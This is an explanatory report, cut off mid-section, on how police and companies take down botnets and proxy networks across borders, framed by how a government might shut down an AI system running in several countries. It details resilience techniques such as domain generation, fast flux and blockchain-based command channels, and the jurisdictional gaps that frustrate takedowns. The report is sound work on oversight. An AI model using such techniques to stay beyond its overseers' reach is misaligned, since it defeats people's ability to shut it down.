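# Law-Enforcement Takedowns of Malicious Computing Infrastructure Spread Across Countries, and What They Imply for AI Compute

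## What malicious infrastructure is and what a takedown removes

In cybercrime policing, a takedown is a coordinated action that removes criminals' control of the computers, servers and internet addresses they use, whether or not police arrest anyone. Police and prosecutors run most takedowns together with security companies, and large technology companies sometimes bring their own through the civil courts. The infrastructure is often spread across many countries, and each police force has power only in its own, so a large takedown usually depends on foreign authorities agreeing to act. A government that tried to shut down an AI system running on hardware in several countries would face the same obstacle. No such attempt is known, so cybercrime takedowns are the closest precedent.

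The usual target is a botnet, short for "robot network". *Disrupting Botnets* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) defines it as a network of computers and other devices infected with malware (malicious software) that someone can control remotely without the owners' knowledge. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal banking passwords, install other criminals' malware for a fee, or knock websites offline by having thousands of machines contact them at once, as federal prosecutor Anthony Lewis describes in *Cybercrime and Cyber Threats* (Department of Justice Journal of Federal Law and Practice, 2019).

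### The parts of a criminal network

Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, who proposed a way to detect botnets from their traffic, simplify a botnet to an operator, the command systems, the infected machines and the victims. Police planning a takedown need a more detailed list, because the command systems alone can depend on a hosting company in one country and a domain registry in another.

Most of the network consists of infected devices, many of them old home routers whose makers no longer issue security updates. These devices are harder to count than press releases suggest. In March 2026 authorities took down SocksEscort, a service that sold access to infected routers. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) counts 369,000 compromised devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* instead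 gives 369,000 as the number of internet addresses the service had offered since the summer of 2020, and counts about 8,000 infected routers on sale in February 2026. A home router's address can change, so the smaller number probably better reflects the network's size on any one day.

Operators send instructions to infected devices from a computer called a command-and-control server. They commonly rent this server from a hosting company, and some choose "bulletproof" hosts that knowingly ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Others run the command software on someone else's hacked equipment. In Cyclops Blink, a botnet that US prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, thousands of infected network devices received instructions through a smaller set of infected devices.

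Many operators have their malware find its command server through a domain name, because if the malware carried the server's numerical address instead, losing that one server would cut off every infected machine. The infected machine sends the name to its internet provider's nameserver, a computer that looks up the matching address. If the nameserver has no recent answer stored, it queries the domain registry, the organisation responsible for every name with a given ending, such as .com. The registry directs it to another server, which holds the current record. The operators can change that record through their registrar, the company through which they registered the name, so when they lose a server they point the name at a new one and the infected machines connect to it. Some botnets have no central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet such as Sality, which authorities disrupted in August 2026,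 the infected machines contact one another directly (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026).

A proxy network routes its customers' traffic through other devices, so websites receive those devices' addresses instead of the customers' own. Home connections are the most valuable because their traffic looks like that of ordinary households. When the network company Lumen studied one such service, common security tools flagged only about 10% of its addresses as malicious. The operators also need a way to collect money anonymously. Investigators suspect the people behind SocksEscort of running their own payment platform, which took in more than €5 million in cryptocurrency from customers.

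### One instruction, from operator to router

Enough detail is public about the Anyproxy and 5socks case of May 2025 to trace an instruction through the network. Suppose a customer wants his internet traffic to appear to come from a home in Oklahoma. He opens 5socks.net, one of the service's two sales sites, and pays a subscription of $9.95 to $110 a month in cryptocurrency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted*, a company headquartered in Virginia managed both domain names, while servers around the world hosted the sites.

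The operators now have to make a router carry the customer's traffic. Lumen traced the command servers to Turkey, where five machines handled the infected routers. Four of them communicated over port 80, the numbered channel that ordinary web pages use. The fifth only received data, and Lumen suspects that it stored information from the victims. The customer gets the address of an infected router and the number of a port on it that stays open for 24 hours. The router in Oklahoma forwards whatever he sends without its owner noticing, and the bank or shop that receives the traffic sees it coming from an American home.

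Lumen withheld the details of the malware because other criminals could easily have exploited the same routers, so both the command that opens the port and the link between the sales site and the Turkish servers are inferences from how the service behaved.

Even so, the botnet's geography is clear enough. Lumen saw active infected devices in more than 80 countries, over half of them in the United States. Prosecutors charged four men, three Russians and a Kazakhstani, and the Justice Department did not say where they are, as The Record noted in *Three Russians, one Kazakhstani charged in takedown of Anyproxy and 5socks botnets*. The FBI seized the two domain names under a warrant from a court in Virginia. CyberScoop reported that police in the Netherlands and Thailand seized and disabled the overseas part of the botnet. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention Turkey, but the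 public record does show that Lumen, which runs one of the internet's large long-distance networks, stopped carrying any traffic to or from the command servers there.

### Who can switch off each part

The table sets out the parts, with locations from the Anyproxy and SocksEscort cases.

| Part | Where it might sit | Who can switch it off directly | What a court or police force can add |
|---|---|---|---|
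| Infected device | A home router in Oklahoma | The owner, by updating or replacing it; the internet provider, by disconnecting it | A court can authorise police to remove the malware remotely |
| Command-and-control server | A server in Turkey | The hosting company; network operators can refuse to carry its traffic | Local police can seize the machine under local law |
| Domain name | A .net name managed in Virginia | The registry or registrar, by changing the record; internet providers can block the name for their own customers | A court with power over any of these companies can order the change |
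| Proxy layer | Infected routers in more than 80 countries | Each device's owner, one at a time; whoever cuts off the command servers, for the whole layer | Police can seize the command servers and sales sites on which the layer depends |
| Rented hosting for malware and websites | France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Romania, the United States | The hosting company, by ending the rental | Police in each country can seize the servers there |
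| Payment account | Wherever the company that holds the money does business | The exchange or payment company | A court with power over that company can order a freeze |
| Operator | Russia, Kazakhstan or somewhere else | Nobody but the operator | Police in the country where the person is can make an arrest |

Most of the people in the third column are physically able to act but lack either the knowledge or the duty to do so. Device owners, for example, could unplug an infected router, but they do not know it is infected. Lumen advises restarting routers, installing updates and replacing unsupported models, but this advice reaches only people who look for it. Internet providers are better placed to find the owners, and the Congressional Research Service reports that prosecutors in US cases have asked providers to notify customers with infected devices.

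A court cannot take over a machine itself, but it can order a company to act, and the applicant need not be the government. Microsoft had brought 14 legal actions against botnets as of 2019, most often asking for control of servers and domain names (Lewis, 2019). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Google had seized infrastructure of IPIDEA, a large proxy network, through legal actions early in 2026.

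Network operators such as Lumen carry traffic for criminal infrastructure they don't own, sometimes across several borders. They can therefore block traffic to and from a server in a country whose police have done nothing. The block applies only within their own network, so the server keeps running and can still be reached by other routes.

### Seizure, disruption, clean-up and arrest

Police announcements tend not to distinguish between four outcomes, though any of them can happen without the others. Seizure means authorities take possession or legal control of something, such as a server, a domain name or money. Disruption means the operators can no longer use the network, at least for a while. Clean-up removes the malware from infected machines. Arrest puts a person in custody.

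The disruption of Cyclops Blink cleaned up only part of the network. The US government removed the malware from the command tier, which achieved the immediate aim of severing Russian control. By its own account, it never accessed the thousands of devices below that tier, and those stayed infected until their owners dealt with them.

The StealC case shows that disruption can be short-lived and may have to be repeated. StealC is malware that steals passwords, and police in several countries acted against its servers in June 2026. Its operators adapted their infrastructure and put it back into service, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*. A major part of the new setup ran at a bulletproof host called Virtualine, which German and Dutch police shut down in late October. Between the June action and mid-November, authorities took down 102 StealC servers, 80 of them through the Dutch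 police. The Dutch police have watched continuously for new StealC servers since June, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

The same November action also hit Gootloader, malware that gave ransomware gangs access to victims' networks, and here the operation achieved more of the four. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that the criminals lost control of 14 Gootloader servers and 218 domains, and that 681 infected websites were cleaned. People caught the malware from those websites, but cleaning them does not remove it from computers that were already infected. US authorities say Gootloader has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, worked with internet providers to identify infected systems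 and help notify the victims, as dpa-AFX reported in *Gootloader Malware That Infected Over 25000 Systems Worldwide Dismantled* (2026). Dutch police mention investigative action aimed at the main suspect but do not report an arrest.

Takedowns often don't lead to arrests. The Anyproxy defendants face charges, but that doesn't mean they are in custody. In the SocksEscort operation, authorities took down 24 servers in seven countries, seized 34 domains, disconnected the infected modems from the service and froze about 3.5 million in cryptocurrency (Eurojust gives the sum in euros, CyberScoop in dollars). Neither Eurojust nor the Justice Department reported that anyone was in custody. Operation Endgame, the international campaign behind the StealC and Gootloader actions, had led to 47 arrest warrants since 2024, though a warrant doesn't guarantee an arrest.

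On 3 November 2026, authorities in Albania, Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Kosovo and North Macedonia acted against a company suspected of supplying fake investment websites to fraudsters. They searched 17 locations, seized more than 100 servers and arrested seven people, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Europol-Backed Operation Seizes 100+ Servers Behind Fake Investment Trading Sites, Seven Arrested* (2026). The supplier had premises that police could enter, in countries whose authorities had agreed to take part.

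### Why a warrant stops at the border

Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to carry out its law by police action. It is narrower than the power to make law, and it normally ends at the state's border unless another state consents. The United States can make it a crime for a man abroad to infect a router in Oklahoma, and a grand jury in Oklahoma can indict him, but that does not authorize American agents to enter his flat and arrest him. A judge's power comes from the law of one state. Within that state, a warrant permits officers to do what would otherwise be trespass or theft, and obliges the people it affects to let them. It does neither in another country, where local law decides who may search and seize and local courts give the permission. A hosting company there has no duty to obey the foreign judge, and might break its own country's law by handing over a customer's server.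 If each state could execute its warrants anywhere, no state would control policing on its own territory, and that control is a large part of sovereignty.

American court orders already reflect this limit. When Microsoft wanted foreign domain registries to block or redirect names, the court agreed to "request" that they do so. In the government's case against the Gameover Zeus botnet, some of the domain names belonged to a foreign registry that US orders could not bind, so prosecutors obtained an order against internet providers in the United States instead. When an infected computer looked up one of these names through one of those providers, the provider sent it to an FBI server. The record that the operators controlled, on a server in Russia, did not change, and the order by itself did not protect customers of providers elsewhere.

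Large operations therefore divide the work by territory. In March 2026, US investigators executed warrants against US-registered domains and virtual servers belonging to four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, according to Krebs on Security (2026). CyberScoop reported that the action against the botnets' operators took place in Canada and Germany. For SocksEscort, the United States seized the domains registered there, while Austria, France and the Netherlands took down servers. Eurojust passed judicial requests to Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary and Romania so that orders would be ready on the day of the takedown. Although American prosecutors led the operation and had the evidence, they needed other governments' approval to act against servers in Europe. This raises the question of which parts of such a network one state can remove alone and which require another state's help.

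## Technical methods of cutting operators off from infected machines

An infected machine is of little use to its operators if it receives no new instructions, so the malware has to keep contacting something outside the machine. Depending on its design, it may connect to a server, look up a domain name or ask another infected machine. Investigators can interfere with any of these steps, and sometimes they can order the malware to stop. Seizing a server requires fairly little knowledge of the malware, but to pose as an infected machine or as the operator, investigators have to reverse-engineer the malware to learn exactly which messages it accepts.

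### Seizing servers

Investigators first have to find the server the operators depend on, and the address that infected machines contact may belong only to a relay. In GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords and installed ransomware until authorities disrupted it in 2014, ordinary infected machines communicated with "proxy nodes", which were other infected machines. The proxy nodes relayed commands from the operators and sent encrypted stolen data toward collection servers, as Anthony Lewis describes in the Department of Justice Journal of Federal Law and Practice. Removing one proxy node would have done little to disrupt the operation.

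Investigators also need to know about the backups, and access to one server can reveal the others. An FBI agent examined a server belonging to Kelihos, a large spam botnet, and found the web pages from which its operator ran the network. According to the warrant application in *United States v Levashov* (2018), the pages showed the status of the servers and fallback domain names, used colours to mark those that were ready, and reported whether antivirus companies had noticed any of the servers. Pages like these give investigators a list of targets, but they also help the operator notice quickly when a server or domain name has been lost.

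When police seize the server, the infected machine stays infected. The malware tries to connect, gets no answer, and tries again or moves to the next address it holds. Any program the operators have installed keeps running. Operators with a backup of the server can load it onto another rented one and point the domain name there. Police can prevent this by seizing all the servers at once or by taking the domain name as well.

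Some operators can announce a new server without a domain name. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, read its server addresses from the memo fields of transactions on Solana, a public blockchain whose past entries nobody can delete. It also looked up settings through BitTorrent's distributed hash table, a directory spread across many users' computers. *Disrupting Glassworm*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the takedown, lists four such channels. Closing only one would have left the operators three ways to direct machines to a new server.

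### Redirecting domain names

The advantage of taking over a domain name rather than seizing a server is that the infected machines then connect to the defenders. In a typical US operation, a court orders the registry or registrar to replace the operators' authoritative nameserver, the computer that holds the definitive address for the name, with one that the FBI controls. The FBI then changes that address to the address of its own server, called a sinkhole. Infected machines connect to the sinkhole and receive no commands from the operators.

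The malware stays on the infected machine and keeps looking up the name as before. It may still get the old address for a short time, because internet providers can reuse a stored copy of the record until its time limit expires. After that, it gets the sinkhole's address and connects there. The sinkhole records the internet address of each machine that contacts it, but US operations generally do not collect the contents of communications. Investigators pass the addresses to internet providers so the providers can notify their customers.

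Redirecting domain names also works against fast flux, a technique that the Avalanche network offered to other criminals until authorities acted against it in 2016. Each domain name stayed the same while Avalanche's operators kept changing the address behind it, using infected computers as relays, so any address that defenders blocked would soon have been out of use anyway.

This method requires investigators to know every domain name the malware will try and who controls each one. If the operators keep even one name, they can use it to send the machines new instructions, including new names to try. When the names are written into the malware, analysts can read them from a captured copy. The court orders usually bar further changes to the domains and delay notice to the operators, who could otherwise direct the machines elsewhere before the redirection takes effect.

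### Domain generation and the Conficker calculation

A fixed list of domain names is easy to seize, so some operators switched to domain generation algorithms, which produce a changing list of domains that infected machines check for instructions. The operators have the same algorithm, so they can register one of the upcoming domains in advance and wait for the machines to connect.

GameOver Zeus used a domain-generation algorithm as a fallback. At least once a week it generated 1,000 domain names, and an infected machine tried them until a server answered and supplied a new list of other infected machines. Security researchers worked out the algorithm and used it to calculate future names, so the court order could cover them before the malware generated them. CrowdStrike describes two large lists, one of Russian (.ru) names and one of all the rest. The American internet providers' blocks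 on foreign names became unnecessary once ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, helped with the operation.

Some domain-generation algorithms use a figure such as a currency exchange rate as an input. Nobody can calculate the domain names until that figure is published, so defenders cannot list them months ahead.

The other difficulty is the number of domain names, and the standard example is Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. By the usual account, a 2009 version generated 50,000 candidate names a day across more than 100 national registries, and each infected machine tried 500 of them at random.

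Suppose the operators register *r* of the day's names. A single try reaches a registered name with probability *r*/50,000, so it misses with probability 1 − *r*/50,000. The machine fails that day only if all 500 tries miss. The chance that it reaches the operators is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *r*/50,000)^500

The formula treats the tries as independent. If a machine never tries the same name twice in a day, its chance is very slightly higher.

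| Names the operators register that day | Chance that a given machine reaches one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Even one registered name, as in the first row, is useful to an operator. If a million machines were infected, about 10,000 of them would contact that name in a day. If the operator registered one new name every day for a month, about 26% of the machines would make contact at least once, assuming they were switched on every day.

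Blocking most of the names does not necessarily reduce these chances, because they depend on how many names the operators register, and the operators can use any that remain unblocked. Suppose the 50,000 names are spread evenly over 100 registries, 500 to each. If 99 registries block their names and one refuses, the operators can still register 100 names at the last registry and reach 63% of the machines, the same share as if nobody had blocked anything. If they register all 500, they reach 99%.

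This is why blocking Conficker required cooperation from registries in many countries. A US court could bind registries in the United States, but most of the domains on the list would have remained available elsewhere. The registries also had to keep cooperating every day, because a machine that reached its operators even once could download new malware with a different way of finding them.

### Feeding false peer lists to Kelihos

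Each machine in a peer-to-peer botnet stores a list of other machines' addresses, called its peer list. Defenders can join the network by posing as infected machines and put false addresses on these lists.

Investigators have to know which infected machines keep the botnet connected. Most home and office computers sit behind a router or firewall that lets connections out but blocks unexpected ones coming in. Other infected machines can't contact them directly, so the botnet relies on the minority that anyone on the internet can reach.

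Kelihos was built this way. Its operator, the Russian Pyotr Levashov, used it to send spam, steal passwords and install other criminals' malware for a fee. In April 2017, Kelihos had between 25,000 and 100,000 infected computers, only 5–10% of them in the United States, according to FBI agent Elliott Peterson's *Application for a Search Warrant* (April 2017). About 10% of the infected machines were "router nodes", which other machines could reach directly. The rest were "worker nodes", which regularly contacted a router node to exchange peer lists and collect jobs. A worker added any new addresses to its list until the list held 3,000. If none of its peers answered, it got a new list from one of several domains written into the malware, which Kelihos's administrators called "Golden Parachute Domains".

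To interfere with this exchange, the defenders had to know how a machine updated its list and what it did when all its peers disappeared. They also had to produce messages that Kelihos would accept. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* explains that Levashov had made this difficult by encrypting the network's traffic in several layers, one of which he had invented himself.

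The operation against Kelihos began on 6 April 2017, with CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation working under the FBI's direction. FBI computers joined the network as peers. When an infected machine exchanged peer lists with them, they sent back the address of the FBI's sinkhole instead of the addresses of other infected machines. As the sinkhole's address spread through the botnet, more and more infected machines contacted only the sinkhole. Kelihos also had a filter list of addresses with which an infected machine must not communicate, and the FBI added the existing router nodes to it.

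A machine that had lost its peers would have contacted one of the fallback domains, where Levashov could have supplied working addresses again. Court orders therefore required the registries for the US-based domain endings to point these domains at the sinkhole too. The domain blocking began on 8 April, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2017).

Speed and secrecy mattered because Levashov could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours. He had already done so when researchers set up sinkholes or published papers on its weaknesses. Kelihos had come back from several earlier takedowns, sturdier each time. This time he could not repair it because he was arrested in Spain at about the time the operation began.

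The infected machines were now under nobody's criminal control, but they were still infected. Peterson's later *Application for a Search Warrant* (November 2017) gives the number that contacted the sinkhole in each period:

| Period in 2017 | Infected computers contacting the sinkhole |
|---|---|
| 6–14 April | 52,755 |
| 31 May – 14 June | 23,329 |
| 23 August – 5 September | 11,326 |
| 14–28 November | 7,694 |

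That is a fall of about 85%, although the affidavit's text gives only "more than 70 percent". The FBI credited its clean-up efforts, which included sending victims' addresses to internet providers and national computer emergency teams around the world. But a computer would also drop out of the counts if its owner threw it away or stopped using it, so the counts don't establish how much of the fall was due to the FBI. Some computers first appeared at the sinkhole well after April, probably because they had been switched off until then.

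For the same reason, defenders have to keep a sinkhole running for longer than a week. The FBI told the court that reaching every machine might take many weeks, and on 30 May 2018, almost 14 months after the first warrant, it was still applying for new warrants.

### The Sality operation of 31 August 2026

Sality was older than Kelihos and by 2026 had fewer infected machines, but it was harder to take over. It began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people shared those files or carried them on removable drives. It later became a peer-to-peer botnet whose only function was to install other malware. At its peak, it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to Europol figures in The Brussels Times. The newspaper also reports that more than 11 million internet addresses were linked to Sality over the years. CrowdStrike's *Peer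 Pressure* (2026) counts just over 15,000 infected machines at the time of the takedown.

These machines belonged to two networks, versions 3 and 4, which shared most of their code but could not communicate with each other. Each machine kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that anyone on the internet could reach. Every 40 minutes, it checked whether those super peers were online. Those that answered gained reputation, and those that repeatedly failed to answer eventually dropped off the list.

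Sality never checked whether a new peer was really infected, so any reachable computer that gave the correct replies could join. The operator could not easily fix this serious weakness. Sality embedded itself in other program files, so a corrected version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, and the botnet would have split. Its communication protocol had stayed the same for about 20 years.

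CrowdStrike used the 40-minute check to replace the super peers with its own servers. The steps were:

1. It sent messages during the check that made an infected machine discard the real super peers on its list.
2. It put the addresses of its sinkholes into the emptied list.
3. It did this to the super peers first, because they carried the operator's instructions to everyone else.
4. For machines behind routers and firewalls, which it could not contact, it waited until they contacted a sinkhole and then cleared their lists.

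One company could isolate the infected machines through the network, which stopped them from receiving new malware directly from their peers or learning new web addresses from which to download it. But an isolated machine might still hold an old set of addresses, so police or courts in four countries had to act against the download sites at the same time. The last sets that the operator distributed contained nine addresses, including ones with Hungarian, Romanian and French endings. The United States seized Sality-linked domains at home, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

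The operation left the machines infected. CrowdStrike warns that malware Sality had already installed remains active. For the previous eight years, Sality had mainly installed EggJagger, which replaces cryptocurrency addresses on the victim's clipboard with the operator's. EggJagger can presumably keep doing this without new instructions, so some victims could still lose money. Infected files can probably also keep infecting other computers, since that never depended on the operator. The Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers and national response teams to find the infected machines' owners.

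CrowdStrike, which carried out the operation, describes the machines behind routers and firewalls as "permanently isolated". This claim concerns the existing networks. CrowdStrike places the operator in the Russian region of Bashkortostan. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that the authorities announced no arrests and that it is unclear whether the operator will try to build a replacement.

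Sality accepted anyone as a peer, but it ran only programs that carried the operator's digital signature, which it checked with a public key included in each version. Without the matching private key, defenders could not have signed a removal program of their own. This may explain why they cut the infected machines off from the operator and left the cleaning to the owners.

### Ordering the malware to stop

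A removal command goes further than a sinkhole because it changes what the infected machine does. To send one, investigators have to control a server that the malware accepts commands from, and know the command format and any required keys. They also have to test the command carefully, since a mistake could damage thousands of victims' computers.

US authorities used a substitute command server against Coreflood in 2011. A court allowed a non-profit organisation to run the server, which replied to infected computers that contacted it with an instruction that made Coreflood stop running. Because the program remained on the disk and might start again, Microsoft released an update to its malware removal tool on the same day so that Windows computers could delete it.

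Citadel, which stole banking passwords, also blocked connections to antivirus companies and switched off the Windows firewall, which made it hard for owners to clean their machines. Lewis reports that in Microsoft's 2013 case against Citadel, a court allowed Microsoft to place "curative" files on its substitute servers. These files stopped Citadel's harmful activity, prevented it from contacting its other command servers and let infected computers reach antivirus websites again.

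Operators can replace a seized server, but once the malware is removed from the infected machines, they have to infect those machines again or use other malware they installed earlier. A command to remove one program leaves the others in place, and offline computers do not receive it until they reconnect.

The largest well-known case is QakBot, which spread mainly through spam emails and gave ransomware gangs a way into victims' networks. In August 2023 the FBI gained access to QakBot's infrastructure and redirected its traffic through servers under FBI control. The FBI then used QakBot's own ability to install files to make infected computers download a program, written by law enforcement, that uninstalled QakBot. The program did not remove any other malware.

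The Justice Department said at the time that investigators had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, including more than 200,000 in the United States. These figures count infected machines, not successful removals. Roughly 500,000 of the computers were therefore in other countries, and the FBI's servers sent the uninstall instruction to machines there too.

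## Warrants and court orders used in the United States

When the FBI had its uninstall program sent to computers infected with QakBot, it changed software on machines whose owners had not agreed and mostly did not know. An agent who did this without a court's permission would risk breaking the same computer-crime law as the hackers. Anthony Lewis explains in the Department of Justice Journal of Federal Law and Practice that prosecutors have to decide whether the order will go to the FBI or to a third party such as a domain registry. The kind of order depends on that choice, because a warrant permits agents to act, while an injunction can oblige a company to act.

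### What a search warrant requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and, with some exceptions, requires officers to get a warrant first. An officer has to swear to facts that give a judge "probable cause", and the warrant has to specify the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The Congressional Research Service places probable cause above reasonable suspicion but below proof that something is more likely true than false. The officer has to show a likelihood that the items are connected with a crime and that the search will find them in the place named. The items can be evidence of a crime or an "instrumentality", meaning something used to commit it.

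Malware on a victim's computer is both evidence of the break-in and a tool the hackers use to commit further crimes. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal warrants, allows officers to seize or copy electronic information as well as physical objects. Until 2016, magistrate judges, the junior federal judges who handle most warrant applications, could generally authorise searches only within their own districts. This made it difficult to get warrants against botnets, whose infected computers can be spread across many of the 94 federal districts.

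### Injunctions, forfeiture and orders for information

An injunction is a civil court order to do something or to stop doing it. 18 U.S.C. § 1345 lets the Attorney General sue to stop certain frauds, and § 2521 allows the same for unlawful interception of communications, which includes malware that captures banking passwords on their way to the bank. A suit against a botnet names its operators as defendants, but the useful instructions in the order are usually directed at registries, registrars or internet providers. Prosecutors generally apply for the order without telling the operators.

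A botnet that only flooded websites with traffic would probably fit neither statute well, since flooding a website doesn't have to involve fraud or interception. A bill introduced in the 2021–22 Congress would have extended § 1345 to hacking that damages at least 100 computers within a year.

Forfeiture law lets the government take property that criminals used or earned. Criminal forfeiture follows a conviction, while civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against the property. A judge can issue a seizure warrant early on for either kind. In 2018 prosecutors used criminal forfeiture law to seize a domain name in a botnet's command system. Sometimes prosecutors need only a seizure warrant, as in Lewis's example of a botnet run by the Sofacy hacking group.

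Prosecutors also use court orders to collect information. A stored-communications warrant requires a service provider to disclose a customer's records or messages. In 2023, prosecutors obtained one for customer information about QakBot's infrastructure. A pen-trap order lets investigators record which addresses contact a server, but not what they send. The FBI uses pen-trap orders to list the victims whose computers connect to a sinkhole.

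| Instrument | What prosecutors must show | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search warrant | Probable cause that evidence or tools of a crime are in a particular place | Agents search and seize, generally within the judge's district |
| Remote-access warrant, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) | Probable cause, and hacked computers in at least five districts | Agents search those computers over a network and copy or seize data |
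| Forfeiture seizure warrant | Probable cause that the law allows forfeiture of the property | The government takes control of a domain name, server or money |
| Injunction under § 1345 or § 2521 | That someone is committing, or is about to commit, a covered fraud or an unlawful interception | The court orders operators to stop and companies to block or redirect |
| Stored-communications warrant | Probable cause | A provider must hand over records or messages |
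| Pen-trap order | A prosecutor's certification that the information is likely to be relevant to a current investigation | Investigators record addresses but not contents |

One operation can need several kinds of warrants and court orders. In the 2017 operation against the Kelihos botnet, warrants covered the FBI's use of false peers, a civil order required registries to redirect the fallback domains, and prosecutors sought a pen-trap order to record victims' IP addresses.

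### Coreflood and GameOver Zeus

The US government's first botnet takedown was of Coreflood, according to *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024). In April 2011 the Justice Department asked a federal court in Connecticut for a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that a judge can grant before hearing the other side. The order authorised a substitute server that told Coreflood to stop running.

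In the Coreflood takedown, the government was cautious about how it affected people's computers. The server answered machines that contacted it but never opened a connection itself. *No Server Left Behind* (Iftimie, 2021), by a former Justice Department official, recounts that victims also received information on how to opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood.

The number of infected machines in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. Edgar credits internet providers, which warned their customers and offered them removal tools, and sees the remaining infections as a sign of the limits of voluntary clean-up. The stop command and Microsoft's removal tool probably also contributed to the fall.

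To take down the GameOver Zeus botnet in 2014, prosecutors sued in western Pennsylvania under both § 1345 and § 2521. They had grounds for both because the botnet's operators intercepted bank passwords and used them for fraudulent transfers estimated at more than $100 million. The court ordered registries to block and redirect the botnet's domain names.

Prosecutors relied on injunctions partly because they could not get a warrant in every district where infected computers might be. But injunctions did not let the government collect the contents of communications, and some of the information investigators need from infected machines to map a botnet could count as contents.

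### Lawsuits by companies

Some techniques in these government cases came from Microsoft's lawsuits. Lewis traces the takeover of malware's domain names to Microsoft's 2010 case against the Waledac botnet. The order requiring internet providers to block GameOver Zeus domains followed one Microsoft won in 2013 against another botnet, ZeroAccess.

A company cannot apply for a search warrant or sue under § 1345, so it has to sue the operators under a law that private parties can enforce. Microsoft has relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal hacking law), trademark law, and older common-law claims such as trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property). To get a preliminary injunction, a company also has to persuade the judge that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair.

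The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act lets private parties sue people who injure their business through an organised pattern of crime. Microsoft was using this law against botnets before 2019, but in June 2026 it applied the law to two malware families at once. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) explains that separate criminals developed StealC, which steals passwords, and Amadey, which gains access to computers. Both relied on the same infrastructure, so Microsoft's lawyers treated them as parts of a single conspiracy. Microsoft credits AI tools, including its own Copilot, with cutting some of the malware analysis from hours or days to minutes.

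According to the court papers listed in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the company filed its complaint under seal in Miami on 10 June against five unnamed defendants, and the judge granted a restraining order the next day. The case became public on 24 June, and a preliminary injunction followed on 7 July. Microsoft asked the court to order registries and registrars to disable the domain names or transfer them to Microsoft. The judge also allowed early discovery, which lets a plaintiff demand records from other companies before it knows who the defendants are.

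Microsoft reports disrupting more than 200 command-and-control servers, but Cybersecurity Dive describes the 200 as domains and internet addresses, which could mean fewer machines. The published list of court papers contains only Microsoft's filings and the court's orders, so it gives no sign that anyone has contested the single-conspiracy theory in court.

Companies can also sue abroad without asking a government to forward a request for them. In January 2026 Microsoft obtained court orders in Florida and the United Kingdom against RedVDS, a service that rented disposable virtual computers to fraudsters. It sued in the United Kingdom because a British company hosted RedVDS's infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* calls the case Microsoft's first major legal action outside the United States and its 35th civil action against cybercrime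 infrastructure.

### The 94-district problem and the 2016 rule

An injunction can make a company redirect a domain name, but agents who want to search thousands of infected computers themselves need warrants. In 2013 the Justice Department proposed changing Rule 41, arguing that a large botnet investigation would probably require action in all 94 districts and that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants was "impossible as a practical matter". A committee of the federal judiciary drafted an amendment, which took effect on 1 December 2016.

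The new Rule 41(b)(6)(B) lets one magistrate judge authorise agents to search computers by remote access and "to seize or copy electronically stored information located within or outside that district". Prosecutors have to satisfy these conditions:

- They are seeking the warrant "in an investigation of a violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)", the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act on damaging computers.
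- The targets are "protected computers that have been damaged without authorization".
- The computers are "located in five or more districts".
- The judge sits in a district where "activities related to a crime may have occurred".

A "protected computer" is, in practice, almost any computer connected to the internet. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of a system, so an intruder who installs malware has damaged a computer even if it still works normally. A computer running only software that its owner chose to install, such as an AI model, would not count as damaged. Prosecutors can usually prove that infected machines are in five districts by looking up the approximate locations of their internet addresses. The phrase "outside that district" leaves unclear whether the judge can authorise a search in another country.

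Agents generally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They can ask to act at night, because they may not control when infected machines communicate. They must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, but a judge can delay this, usually for up to 30 days, if early notice might lead the operators to destroy evidence or flee.

The amendment changed which judge can approve a search. It did not mention deleting anything, so the government has had to argue that deleting malware is a way of seizing it.

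### How the Exchange affidavit describes a search

In early 2021 hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange servers, which organisations use to handle their email, through flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. They left small programs called "web shells" on the servers so that they could return later and send commands. Microsoft attributed the first intrusions to Hafnium, a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors. After Microsoft published its findings on 2 March, other hackers used the same flaws. Microsoft's update fixed the flaws but did not remove existing web shells.

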